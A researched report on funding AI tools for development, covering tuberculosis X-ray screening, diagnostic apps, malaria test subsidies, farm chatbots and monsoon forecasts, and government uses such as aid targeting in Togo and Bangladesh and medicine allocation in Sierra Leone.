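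South African figures show why an average cost can mislead. Scott and colleagues modelled 10,000 people, 100 of whom had tuberculosis. Giving everyone a sputum test would find only 65 of them, because the test misses some cases, and would cost $4,698 per patient found and treated. Using the AI product CAD4TB at its developer's threshold of 50 out of 100 would cut the cost to $2,207 per patient but find only 40. Lowering the threshold to 5 would find another 19, at about $6,900 each.

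Testing more people also leads to more mistaken diagnoses. In the same model, testing everyone would wrongly diagnose 198 healthy people, compared with 109 at a threshold of 5 and 20 at a threshold of 50. Those people would take tuberculosis drugs they did not need, so a programme should not simply choose the lowest threshold it can afford.

### Failures in new populations

CAD4TB's recommended threshold caught just 62% of the South African cases that Scott and colleagues examined. To catch 90%, a programme would have to lower the threshold to 5, which would flag more than half of the people without tuberculosis. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. A threshold of 50 had caught 90% of cases in an earlier evaluation elsewhere but would have caught only 64% in South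 Africa. The two South African studies probably share some patients, so they are not fully independent.

Software updates can cause the same problem within one country. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) tested three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from rural South Africa. At a threshold of 40, version 5 missed 20% of cases, version 6 missed 11% and version 7 missed 33%. The versions were about equally good at distinguishing sick people from healthy ones, but their scores were distributed differently. A clinic that upgraded from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed three times as many cases.

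A programme can partly fix these failures by choosing a new threshold. In the study by Scott and colleagues, expert readers looking for signs of active tuberculosis caught 71% of cases and cleared 64% of healthy people. CAD4TB did better on both counts at a threshold of 24. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* reports that an earlier version of CAD4TB also met the World Health Organization's accuracy target in Kenya. A Nigerian programme referred people for further tests at a score of 50 or more (Useni, Odume and colleagues, 2025, *Comparative analysis of the impact of portable digital X-ray on TB screening*). That threshold may suit Nigeria better than South Africa, but the programme would need local data to know.

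Changing the threshold helps less with patients whose lungs are already scarred. Qin and colleagues found that qXR, at a threshold of 0.5, wrongly flagged 63% of people who had previously had tuberculosis, compared with 13% of others. Newer models have not solved the problem. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested research models at thresholds meant to catch 95% of cases. One of them, CheXficient, wrongly flagged 14% of healthy people in one collection of X-rays and 84% in another.

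Only an estimated 5 to 10% of the training images for the skin app that did badly in Uganda showed black skin, and changing the app's threshold cannot make up for missing examples. Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, tested it on 123 photographs that patients had sent to a telehealth company in early 2018. Its top five suggestions never included the right answer for fungal infections, the most common group in the sample.

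The Ugandan study is small, and general practitioners, not skin specialists, supplied the correct answers. Its figures are also inconsistent, since it reports that the app ranked the right diagnosis first for 80% of 20 dermatitis images, which would be 16, but for only 11 images in the whole sample. Even so, the app did badly enough overall to justify a local test before anyone buys one like it. The version tested is now old, but a 2025 review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, describes skin AI as still trained largely on lighter skin.

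### Checking malaria tests in Kenyan drug shops

Software can also read a test to determine who gets a subsidy. Fewer than one in ten people with suspected malaria get tested in private pharmacies, and more than 65% of sales of a common malaria drug go to people who don't have the disease, according to MESA, which tracks malaria research. Subsidizing the drug alone would encourage more of these sales. Subsidizing it only for people who test positive avoids this, but the donor needs proof of each result, because a shop could otherwise claim every customer tested positive.

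Maisha Meds, which supplies stock and sales software to pharmacies, runs a programme in which customers with a fever get a cheaper rapid malaria test and software reads an image of the result. Customers who test positive can buy a good malaria drug at a reduced price. The pharmacy also receives a payment. DIV Fund's *Scaling a Digital Approach to Targeted Malaria Treatment* reports that the programme increased appropriate care by 300% in a randomised trial. The fund backs the project, but the World Bank also reports that testing rose significantly and that the cost of treatment per infected person fell.

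*Digitally Targeted Incentives for Malaria Case Management in Kenya*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, varied the subsidies for patients and the payments to pharmacies, and compared both with normal business. It therefore measured the effect of the money, not whether software checks results better than a clerk looking at the same photographs, though software should be cheaper once there are thousands of images a day. In another trial, incentives of this kind did not clearly increase testing, and the researchers could not be sure that shops had passed on the subsidy because many customers did not know what they had paid for the drug.

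A grant from Development Innovation Ventures, then a US government programme, helped Maisha Meds grow from 200 pharmacies to more than 1,000 in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The market is unlikely to supply the subsidies, because customers often choose the cheapest drug and skip the test, and needless treatment also harms others by adding to drug resistance. But the subsidies are a recurring cost, so a funder should compare the cost per correctly treated patient with what the health ministry could pay later.

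### What happens to patients after screening

A tuberculosis diagnosis is more likely than a cancer diagnosis to lead to effective treatment, because a course of drugs cures most patients and national programmes usually supply it. The Nigerian camps worked alongside such a programme. Treatment also stops people from infecting others, and in a smaller South African sample, CAD4TB at a threshold of 5 flagged all 44 people who were probably infectious.

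Garg and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Malawi that gives some direct evidence that screening leads to treatment. The trial offered AI-read X-rays and HIV tests to adults with symptoms at a health centre. Patients started treatment sooner and staff found more cases, but the programme was not cost-effective within the trial's eight weeks, which is too short a time to count most of the deaths and infections that earlier treatment might prevent. Scott and colleagues assume in their costs that everyone diagnosed starts treatment, so a programme where some patients don't would pay more for each person treated.

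Eye screening has a similar gap. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and early treatment can often prevent blindness. Tamil Nadu, India, has introduced large-scale AI screening, but the World Bank gives no figures for how many patients were treated or kept their sight. In Rwanda, patients were 30% more likely to follow up a referral when AI read their images than when a person read them later. Speed probably explains much of the gain, since patients could learn their result before they went home. The Rwandan clinics used Cybersight, a free nonprofit platform, so anyone proposing a new eye-reading product would need to show what it adds.

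### What a grant can add to a commercial market

More than 20 AI products for detecting tuberculosis are on sale, from firms in countries including India, the Netherlands, South Korea and China. Qin and colleagues tested 12 and found that most performed similarly. One of the two most accurate came from Nexus, a small South African firm founded in 2022, which built its product on a Google model, according to Google's *Meet the Pretoria team using AI to spot lung disease*. A grant to develop another such product would probably add very little.

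Poor patients seldom pay for the software. Donors and international agencies supply much of the money, and national tuberculosis programmes use the equipment. Nigeria, for example, introduced ten portable X-ray machines in eight states and screened 94,694 people in nine months of 2022, according to *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB*.

**Independent validation** is the best use of a small grant, for the same reasons that trials of tools like AI Consult are worth funding. The Canadian government paid for the test of 12 products, and the researchers ran the software on their own server so that developers never received the images. Qin and colleagues want a permanent centre to repeat such tests. A funder could pay to collect X-rays with matching sputum results in several countries and to test each new software version on them before clinics install it. This would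 cost far less than a new screening study after every update, though the collections would need fresh images as patients and X-ray machines change.

**Follow-up tests and treatment** may cost more than the machines. A portable X-ray set with software and a longer warranty costs up to $100,000, or about $20,000 a year over five years. If it screened 100 people a day at the Ugandan threshold of 0.1, about 4,300 people a year would be sent for sputum tests, and the test supplies would cost roughly $51,000 a year. A donor who buys only the machine could leave the ministry with the larger bill. Min and colleagues urge donors to pay for tests and treatment as well as equipment. They also say they have seen systems left unused or used wrongly because nobody provided instructions and support.

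Machines are worth buying where staff will use them on most days, many cases have no symptoms, and the ministry has not already budgeted for the machines. Buying in bulk could lower the price, especially with many similar products competing. The Stop TB Partnership, whose staff led the Nigerian cost study, already publishes a catalogue of equipment prices through its Global Drug Facility, so a funder should ask how much further its order would lower those prices. The funder should also avoid a long contract with one firm, since a rival may soon sell a better or cheaper version.

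Helping a firm get **regulatory approval** is a weaker use of grant money, because certification helps the firm sell its own product. Helping regulators is easier to justify. Some countries allow portable X-ray machines only in shielded rooms, which defeats much of the purpose of making them portable. Changing that rule safely could allow better use of machines that donors have already bought. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make firms disclose what changes in each update. Rethink Priorities considers regional centres that share regulatory expertise promising, but is unsure what they would cost or whether governments want them. Before paying to set one up, a funder could ask which regulators would use it.

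## AI advice and weather forecasts for farmers

AI chatbots can answer individual farmers' questions, much as an extension agent would, while AI weather models can produce forecasts that everyone in a district can use. Donors often fund both in the same grant, but the two differ in their economics and in the evidence for them.

### How an AI adviser answers a question

FarmerChat, an advice service from the nonprofit Digital Green, had more than 2.1 million users by September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026). Digital Green built it with three partners, one of which, Gooey.ai, brought experience testing language models (*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, 2026).

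Suppose a woman in the Indian state of Bihar tells such a service, in Hindi, that her tomato leaves are turning yellow. Speech recognition software converts the recording to text, and a language model identifies her question and any missing details. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes a similar Indian service, Krishi Sathi, which sends follow-up questions until it has enough information to answer. The service then searches a database of farming material that experts have selected, and the language model uses the passages found to write an answer. Another program reads the answer aloud.

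AI models are less likely to produce a made-up answer, or one suited to a different climate, if they first search a chosen database (retrieval-augmented generation). The World Bank warns that advice that works in Kenya's Rift Valley could do harm in Bihar. The wrong pesticide dose can ruin a crop or poison the person spraying it.

A failure at any step can spoil the answer. As an invented example, if the software understands 90% of questions, finds the right passage for 80% of those, and summarises 95% of those passages correctly, only about 68% of farmers get a sound answer. The search may be the weakest step. In the test of crop advice described earlier, FarmerChat's model retrieved only about half of the correct responses, even after extra training. A funder should therefore have local agronomists judge the final spoken answers to real recordings, including recordings of women and of people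 with strong dialects.

Outsiders have had trouble checking FarmerChat. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which describes a rival system, reports that its developers wanted to include FarmerChat in a comparison, but users had to upload their own material or join a registered team. The developers had an interest in making their own system look good, but a funder can easily resolve the complaint by requiring Digital Green to give independent testers an account.

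### What an adviser costs and what it achieves

The World Bank estimates that the full cost of in-person advice is $30 to $35 per farmer a year, including staff, travel and training. A yearly session in Gujarat costs only $8.50, so the two estimates probably count different things. Showing videos to groups of farmers costs about $3.50 per farmer. The phone service Ama Krushi became much cheaper as it grew. The table also includes the cost of India's monsoon forecasts for comparison.

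| Service | Cost per farmer |
|---|---|
| Advice in person | $30–35 |
| Group videos | about $3.50 |
| Ama Krushi, almost 600,000 farmers | about $2 |
| Ama Krushi, 1.4 million farmers | $0.76 |
| Ama Krushi, 5 million farmers | under $0.20 |
| Monsoon forecast by text, 38 million farmers | $0.027 |

There is no equally solid cost figure for AI advisers. The World Bank repeats an estimate that they could cut costs tenfold compared with earlier digital services, but its source is OpenAI's own web page about Digital Green. A tenfold cut from the price of group videos would bring the cost to 35 cents, more than Ama Krushi now costs. The bank also suggests that a conversation costs less than $1, but serving a farmer who has ten conversations a year could then cost anything up to $10. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* says the organization saves money by adapting a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o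 Mini, instead of relying on the largest ones. A funder should ask for last year's total spending divided by the number of farmers who asked at least one question.

Claimed harvest gains are much larger for AI advisers than for older phone services. Virtual Agronomist, from the African soil-information company iSDA, covered 200,000 plots in its first year. Its users had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it, and early assessments found that their profits were 2.7 to 4.7 times what they had been before. In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose 38% among farmers who received fertiliser advice tailored to each plot in a programme run by CGIAR, an international network of farm research centres.

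These figures probably overstate what the advice achieved. Farmers who sign up for an app may be more skilled or have more money for fertiliser, as the World Bank itself points out about Virtual Agronomist. Randomised trials of phone advice found average yield gains of roughly zero to 4%. Better-tailored advice might raise yields more, but it is unlikely to nearly double them.

The World Bank also cites benefits of $9 to $15 for each dollar spent on Ama Krushi. That estimate comes from the randomised trial of Ama Krushi's phone service in Odisha, so it is weak evidence of a chatbot's benefits. Another of the Bank's examples, the Indian government chatbot Kisan e-Mitra, handled about 2.7 million queries in 186 days, but they were about a cash benefit rather than crops.

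**FarmerChat has data on usage and on what farmers say they did, but none yet on harvests or incomes.** Women make up 35% of its users, but that figure does not show whether the answers are as useful to them as to men. Reaching more women may require trainers as well as software. Rwanda's Digital Ambassadors Program sent trainers into 12 districts and taught nearly 42,000 people to use digital services. If FarmerChat needs similar help, the grant should cover the cost.

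A funder also has to consider what farmers could use instead. Devex's *How AI is guiding India's farmers through climate change* names two other advice apps, KisanGPT and Krushimandi, and reports that downloads of such apps are rising fast. FarmerChat was one of five services developed in a single initiative, and another involved DigiFarm, a Safaricom subsidiary. Several donors could easily pay for the same database and tests. A voice adviser for people who have basic phones and speak a language few services support still has a stronger case for funding than another smartphone app in Hindi.

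### Why good forecasts became cheap

In traditional weather forecasting, computers divide the atmosphere into boxes and use physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them. Each forecast takes thousands of hours of processor time, according to Outlook Business, and the infrastructure can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which many poor countries could not afford.

AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Training them takes a great deal of computing, but producing a forecast takes very little. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who co-directs the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, says a trained model can be 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one and run on a laptop. Google's GraphCast beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. Google, Nvidia and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts have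 made models openly available, so a weather office can produce forecasts without training its own model.

AI weather models still have to be tested locally, because one that predicts European temperatures well may be poor at predicting when steady rain will reach a village in Bihar. Researchers working with India's government tested several against 60 years of rain-gauge records, using a definition of monsoon onset that accounts for the risk of a dry spell soon afterwards. The University of Chicago reports that the best forecast blended historical data with Google's NeuralGCM and the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Such testing will be harder in countries with fewer rain gauges. Physics-based models may also remain better at predicting unprecedented extreme events, since AI models have no past examples of them to learn from.

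A forecast is close to a public good, because one more farmer can use it at almost no cost and a farmer who pays for it can tell the whole village. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), from the Innovation Commission at the University of Chicago, argues that firms therefore struggle to sell forecasts to farmers and that governments should provide them free. The commission accepts that firms can sell forecasts to governments and agribusiness or fund them through advertising, so the market failure is worst for poor farmers whose crops no large company buys.

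### An experiment with monsoon forecasts

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to choose crops and rent land before they know when the monsoon will come. Some expect it up to four weeks earlier than others do. When the rains have come three weeks late, cotton yields have been 6.9 to 11.5% lower and rice yields 2.7 to 4.5% lower.

In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025), Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested whether a monsoon forecast would help farmers. In 2022 they randomly assigned 100 villages to receive the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance, and 100 to receive neither, and included about five farmers from each village. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany about 40 days before the monsoon. It predicted first rains between 11 and 19 June, then a dry spell, then continuous rain after 29 June.

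The forecast was for an average year, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one. Before the forecast, the researchers had asked farmers what they expected, so they could compare each group with similar farmers in villages without the forecast. The table uses figures from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. The profit estimates are very uncertain.

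| What the forecast meant | Land farmed | Crop choice | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news (later than expected) | 22% less | 31% less likely to add a crop | $341 lower |
| About as expected | No change | No change | No change |
| Good news (earlier than expected) | 21% more | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop | $493 higher |

Farmers clearly used the forecast, and those who got good news also spent considerably more on their farms. The effect on profits is less clear, partly because floods hit many of the villages that July. Burlig and colleagues found results closer to what they expected when they excluded the flooded farmers, but that is weaker evidence than a result for the whole sample.

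Across all three groups, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 93 cents a month, and an overall measure of wellbeing rose slightly. Both gains were only just statistically significant. Non-food spending did not change.

It is unclear whether farmers who got bad news benefited from the forecast. They planted less and apparently earned less from farming than similar farmers who never saw the forecast. Some seem to have put more work into other businesses, but the estimated extra profit from these was only $80 and could easily be due to chance. They may have benefited in other ways, such as taking on less risk. The combined 7% does not show whether they ate better, so a later trial should recruit enough of them to find out.

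The experiment also covered only one year, in which the forecast was right. Tests on the past fifty years suggest that such forecasts would be right about 73% of the time. At that rate, they would stop benefiting farmers on average if a wrong forecast cost them more than 2.7 times what a right one earned them. Arun Shanker, an Indian crop scientist quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), warns that if the predicted date is too early, seedlings can die and farmers may have to sow again.

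Other trials are mostly encouraging. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers changed what they did in response to forecasts in five of six randomised trials. In Pakistan, for instance, they irrigated less when heavy rain was forecast. The exception was the trial of Reuters Market Light, whose users received up to a hundred messages a month and may have overlooked the forecasts among them. Estimates of the benefit from four trials range from $5 to $141 per farmer, depending heavily on the place and the forecast.

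### India's forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2024 Precision Development, the nonprofit behind Ama Krushi, sent monsoon forecasts to 9.45 million Indian farmers. In 2025 the agriculture ministry took over distribution and texted AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, two to four weeks before the rains. The monsoon reached southern India early that year and then stalled. The AI forecasts had predicted the stall three weeks ahead, and the Innovation Commission reports that farmers received no other warning of it.

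The ministry already had the farmers' phone numbers, so sending the messages cost less than half a cent per farmer. Producing the forecasts and testing the wording brought the cost to 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total. The Gates Foundation, the University of Chicago and AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by Gates and the United Arab Emirates, supported the technical work.

The measured effects are much more limited than the reach. Agritimes reports that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, such as when to sow or which crop to grow. Precision Development's monitoring relied on phone surveys, in which farmers may exaggerate, and some would have changed their plans anyway. In Odisha, the survey also deliberately included more farmers who had listened to earlier calls, so an unadjusted average would be too high.

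A randomised test in Odisha compared farmers who got voice calls and texts with farmers who got only texts (PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*). Everyone in the test received the forecast, so the test can measure whether calls add anything to texts, but not the effect of the forecast itself.

Michael Kremer, an economist who co-directs the Chicago forecasting initiative and sits on Precision Development's board, estimates that the programme probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. At a cost of 2.7 cents per farmer, that would require an average gain of about $2.70. The earlier trials suggest this is possible, but nobody measured farmers' gains in 2025. In Telangana, researchers working with a respected research institute explained the forecast in person, and farmers may find a text from a ministry easier to ignore.

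The programme could still be excellent value if its effect were far smaller. If farmers who act on the message gain $5 each, the lowest figure from the four trials, only one in 185 recipients would have to gain that much to cover the cost. This calculation leaves out farmers who lose money in a year when the forecast is wrong.

In May 2026, India's weather service launched its own AI model to forecast when the monsoon will reach 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). It issues a new forecast every Wednesday, with a typical error of about four days. The monsoon's arrival is hard to predict, and the service's separate forecast for the state of Kerala that season was nine days too early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*).

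### The dispute over Africa's Green Revolution alliance

Some African critics doubt that foundations should steer farm technology at all. Their main example is the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), which the Gates and Rockefeller Foundations launched twenty years ago. It promoted commercial seed and synthetic fertiliser in 13 focus countries, aiming to raise yields and incomes and to halve hunger.

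Timothy Wise, a researcher and longtime critic of AGRA, argues in Jacobin's *Bill Gates's African Miracle That Wasn't* (2026) that AGRA may have done more harm than good. By Wise's account, yields in the focus countries have grown more slowly since AGRA began than before, and hunger is up 58%, or 55 million people. Wise also blames the focus on maize and rice for poorer soils and diets. In October 2026, 625 faith leaders called on the Gates Foundation to pay reparations, with support from the United Nations expert on the right to food.

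The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, responded to the letter by offering a meeting between its staff and the faith leaders, tentatively set for 14 December. His response did not address the figures. An evaluation the foundation commissioned from the research firm Mathematica also found that AGRA had missed its main goal of raising incomes and food security for nine million small farmers.

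The figures are better evidence that AGRA fell short than that it caused the damage. Together they imply that the number of hungry people rose from about 95 million to 150 million. But the population of sub-Saharan Africa grew by more than half over those two decades, so the share of people who were hungry may have changed little. Wars, droughts and fertiliser prices also affected harvests, and comparing growth before and after 2006 cannot separate their effects from AGRA's. Still, a programme that promised to halve hunger should have had some visible effect on it.

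An AI adviser could repeat AGRA's mistake if the material in its database recommends bought seed and fertiliser to farmers who would go into debt to pay for them. A funder should ask who chose that material and whether the adviser ever tells a farmer to spend less. Forecasts carry less of this risk, because farmers can use them to plant more, plant less or look for other work, without adopting anything new. The foundation and its grantees should also publish in advance the results that would make them end the programme. Doing this for AGRA might have shortened the argument over it by a decade.

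### Which has the stronger claim on grants

The case for philanthropic funding is stronger for weather forecasts than for AI advice. Firms have little reason to supply forecasts to poor farmers, randomised trials show that farmers act on them, and distribution can cost almost nothing. To reach GiveWell's minimum of six times its benchmark, a tool for very poor farmers has to raise their consumption by roughly $4 to $6 per dollar spent. At India's cost per farmer, an average gain of 11 to 16 cents each would be enough, though the gain would have to be larger for farmers who are less poor.

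Costs will be higher elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $60 million to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa over three years. That is 60 cents a farmer, 22 times the cost in India, excluding government spending. By the same standard, farmers would need to gain an average of $2.40 to $3.60 each. Part of the money will go to adding forecasts to FarmerChat, which has run on an OpenAI model, so the foundation should disclose how much of the money OpenAI will receive in fees.

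The Asian Development Bank has committed $300 million to advanced forecasts for farmers, and the Inter-American Development Bank expects to include forecasts in $280 million of farm loans. Grants to produce forecasts would now add little in India, where the weather service has its own model, but more in countries where nobody has checked which open model predicts the local rains. The Gates Foundation is already paying for such checks in East and West Africa, so a second donor should find out which countries and seasons those checks leave out.

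The other gap is the lack of a trial of forecasts as governments send them. A ministry with a list of phone numbers could randomly choose which areas receive texts in the first season and compare their harvests with the rest. The trial should run for several years so that it includes at least one bad forecast. If neighbours pass the messages on, the ministry would need to randomise by whole district and delay broadcasting the forecasts on radio.

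Grants for AI farm advisers would be best spent on finishing the trials that measure their effects on harvests and incomes, before paying to reach millions more users. Those trials should compare the advisers with a free general chatbot and with a recorded voice service like Ama Krushi, since either might do the job for less. Suppliers can charge for access by requiring a login, and crop buyers or phone companies may have reasons to pay. There will also be a good case for grants to fund wider use if the advisers clearly beat both alternatives for farmers whom no company wants to serve.

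## AI for government work

India's monsoon forecasts cost so little because a small team produced them and the agriculture ministry already had farmers' phone numbers. In much other government work, a few officials similarly make decisions that affect millions of people, such as which clinics get medicines, which firms to inspect or which families receive aid. Governments can buy or commission software for this work themselves, so a foundation needs a particular reason to pay for it.

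### Many users or a few specialists

The World Bank divides government AI into two types. "Front-end" AI has thousands or millions of users, such as teachers planning lessons or citizens asking about benefits. Each user needs a device, a connection and often some training, so the total cost rises as the service grows. "Back-end" AI needs only a small team of specialists, who run it centrally on records the state already holds. Most of the cost is upfront, for cleaning the records, building the model and changing office procedures.

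In a hypothetical example, a lesson planner costs $40 per teacher a year, or $400,000 for 10,000 teachers and $4 million for 100,000. A system that allocates textbooks costs $500,000 to build and $50,000 a year to maintain, whether it covers 1,000 schools or 10,000. A foundation could pay to build the textbook system and leave the ministry with an annual bill it can afford. The lesson planner would be much harder to hand over because its annual cost rises with the number of teachers.

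Governments mostly buy AI for internal functions. The World Bank used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort about six million public contracts, which gave it a sample of nearly 16,000 AI purchases. Of the systems bought, 88.7% served internal functions and only 7.6% used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. About 80% of the contracts came from high-income countries, but the internal share was also about 90% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The figures cover only contracts, so they exclude uses such as civil servants drafting letters with free chatbots.

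### Emergency cash in Togo

In April 2020 Togo's government launched Novissi, a programme that sent cash by mobile money to people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one, so it first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the occupations in the voter register. It then worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor.

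*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers chose the recipients. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the programme covered the poorest 100. They then surveyed about 8,900 phone subscribers over two weeks and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use that went with poverty. The programme had enough money for 29% of the people in those areas and paid the applicants whom the model scored as poorest.

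The table shows what share of the poorest people each method would have found, in Togo and in a later study in Bangladesh. The target was the poorest 29% in Togo and the poorest 21% in Bangladesh.

| Method | Rural Togo | All of Togo (simulated) | Southern Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Detailed household survey | – | 63% | 52% |
| Ten-question household survey | – | 60% | 42% |
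| Choosing the poorest areas | 33–39% | 45–48% | 24% |
| Choosing the poorest occupations | 41% | 52% | – |
| Novissi's original rule (informal workers) | 22% | 24% | – |
| Choice by neighbours | – | – | 26% |
| Lottery | 30% | 29% | 21% |

In rural Togo the phone method missed 53% of the poorest people, while the other methods available at the time missed 59% to 78%. The original rule would have done worse than a lottery. A household survey would have worked better than phone records nationally, but Togo could not run one during the pandemic. Compared with choosing whole areas, phone records reduced the share of poor people missed by 4 to 21% (the World Bank's report gives "421%", evidently a misprint).

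The rural figures are less certain than they look. The researchers could not measure spending in phone interviews, so they judged poverty from people's assets and circumstances, which explain only about half the differences in spending. The figures also cover only people with phones, and in rural Togo 33% of women and 71% of men owned one in 2018–19.

Registration was a larger obstacle than the model's errors, so helping people to register could have achieved more than improving the model. Of every 100 voters in the chosen areas, about 40 tried to register and 29 succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If poor voters registered at the same rate, a model that found 47% of them would have approved about 14 of every 100 poor voters. A perfect model would have raised that to 29, while full registration with the same model would have raised it to 47.

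GiveDirectly, which distributes donors' money, ran the rural programme with the government on a budget of roughly $4–5 million. Officials chose the areas and set the rules, and the scores then determined who qualified. GiveDirectly reports that the government paid more than 140,000 people within weeks.

### A weaker result in Bangladesh

GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh tried a similar method in 2023 in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two traditional methods, a household survey of assets and family circumstances and a meeting at which 12 to 25 neighbours chose the poorest households. To check all three, the researchers measured what 5,000 households consumed.

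Using phone records would have reached 32% of the poorest households, so about two thirds of the money would have gone to families outside the target group. The poorest were harder to pick out by any method because wealth varied less in this small area than it does across a whole country. A shortage of phones was not the main reason, since only 4% of households had none, and those households were on average no poorer than the rest.

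The phone method was cheaper, but the saving was small. With a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to screen, it would have cost about $47,000, compared with $178,000 for the survey, and raised the payment to each chosen family from $229 to $236. An extra $7 per family does not make up for missing so many more of the poor. In Togo, where a survey would have cost more per household and the gap in accuracy was narrower, the same calculation slightly favours phone records.

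The World Bank thinks the method "arguably failed" in Bangladesh and that its accuracy has to improve. The researchers are less negative, and calculate that phone records are the better choice when a programme has less than about $15 for each household it screens, assuming the accuracy found in Bangladesh, or less than $51, assuming that found in Togo. Ten of 95 countries have welfare budgets below both limits, and 66 have budgets above both. The two views are compatible, because a permanent welfare programme in most countries should survey households, while a very small budget or a sudden crisis can justify using phone records.

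The US aid agency USAID and Google's charitable arm funded the pilot, according to GiveDirectly, and the phone companies supplied their records free. Government helpline staff checked the selected families' identities and helped them open mobile-money accounts. In a later survey, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call selection by neighbours fair than selection by phone records. The comparison is rough, because the two programmes paid very different amounts and the phone method had barely been explained to recipients.

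### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government promises free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but some clinics had more than they needed while others ran out. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung and colleagues worked with the government to build a system that would distribute the national stock better, and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. The system forecasts how much of each product every clinic will need, then calculates the most efficient way to divide the available stock, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service.

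The clinics with the fewest staff also keep the worst records. A model that learned only from good records would favour clinics that were already well supplied. The researchers therefore trained their model to learn general patterns, such as seasonal demand, from clinics with good records and apply them to the others. They also estimated each clinic's basic needs from the number of women and children living nearby, using census data and satellite images.

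The researchers trained the model to produce good allocations, even at some expense to forecast accuracy, according to *Behind the Paper*, an account by one of them. An overestimate of 100 doses does little harm when there is plenty for everyone, but it is serious if those doses come from a clinic that then runs out.

In a pilot covering five districts, consumption of the allocated products rose by 19% overall and by 32% at clinics serving poorer and more remote people. Consumption is a reasonable sign that medicines reached patients, but it does not measure how many recovered, and with so few districts, something else may have caused the rise. The system also cannot increase the national stock. The government has since extended it to the whole country, where it covers more than 70 products.

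Three funds at the university's Wharton School paid for the research. The system costs $30 a month in server fees and needs no extra staff, and the researchers have handed it over to the government. The $30 excludes the researchers' time and the weeks Chung spent training officials, who feared the tool would replace them or that they would be blamed for its mistakes. She designed it to look like the spreadsheets they already used. Officials make the final decision and can override any recommendation.

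### Finding bogus firms in India

Under a value-added tax, a firm pays tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has already paid to suppliers. Suppose the rate is 10%, and a firm sells goods for $100,000 after buying $60,000 of supplies. It owes $10,000 minus $6,000, or $4,000. If it buys a fake receipt for another $30,000 of supplies, it can deduct a further $3,000 and pay only $1,000. The seller of the receipt is a bogus firm that exists only on paper and never pays the $3,000. A presentation by Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) cites press reports of a loss of about $300 million in Delhi alone.

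Tax officials can confirm that a firm is bogus by visiting its address, but they have few inspectors. Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues planned to work with the tax authorities in Punjab on a model that would help inspectors decide which firms to visit (ICTD, *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*). They trained the model on several years of tax returns, and inspectors then visited firms that it marked as suspicious. To learn what the model added, the researchers left a random group of firms uninspected (Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues, 2024, *Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms*).

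This tool, mentioned earlier, was accurate but did not bring in significantly more tax, and the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled. Office procedures were part of the reason. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper, also points to selection bias, which can arise when a model learns from the firms that inspectors have already caught. The model may then become very good at finding firms that inspectors would have caught anyway.

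Research money apparently paid for the Indian model, which began as a project of the International Centre for Tax and Development, a research network. But the tax department still had to cancel each registration and pursue the genuine firms that had used the fake receipts, and better predictions did not make that happen. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the tool improved a decision that officials were already making and could carry out themselves.

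### When to pay for something a state could buy

Some government tools should not need a grant. France used AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools and other buildings. Within two years of extending the search nationwide, it had collected about €40 million in extra local tax, more than the programme's estimated cost. A finance ministry that expects such a return can pay for the tool itself. Google already gives 80 countries free flood forecasts comparable to those available in Europe, so a grant for another general flood model would probably add little.

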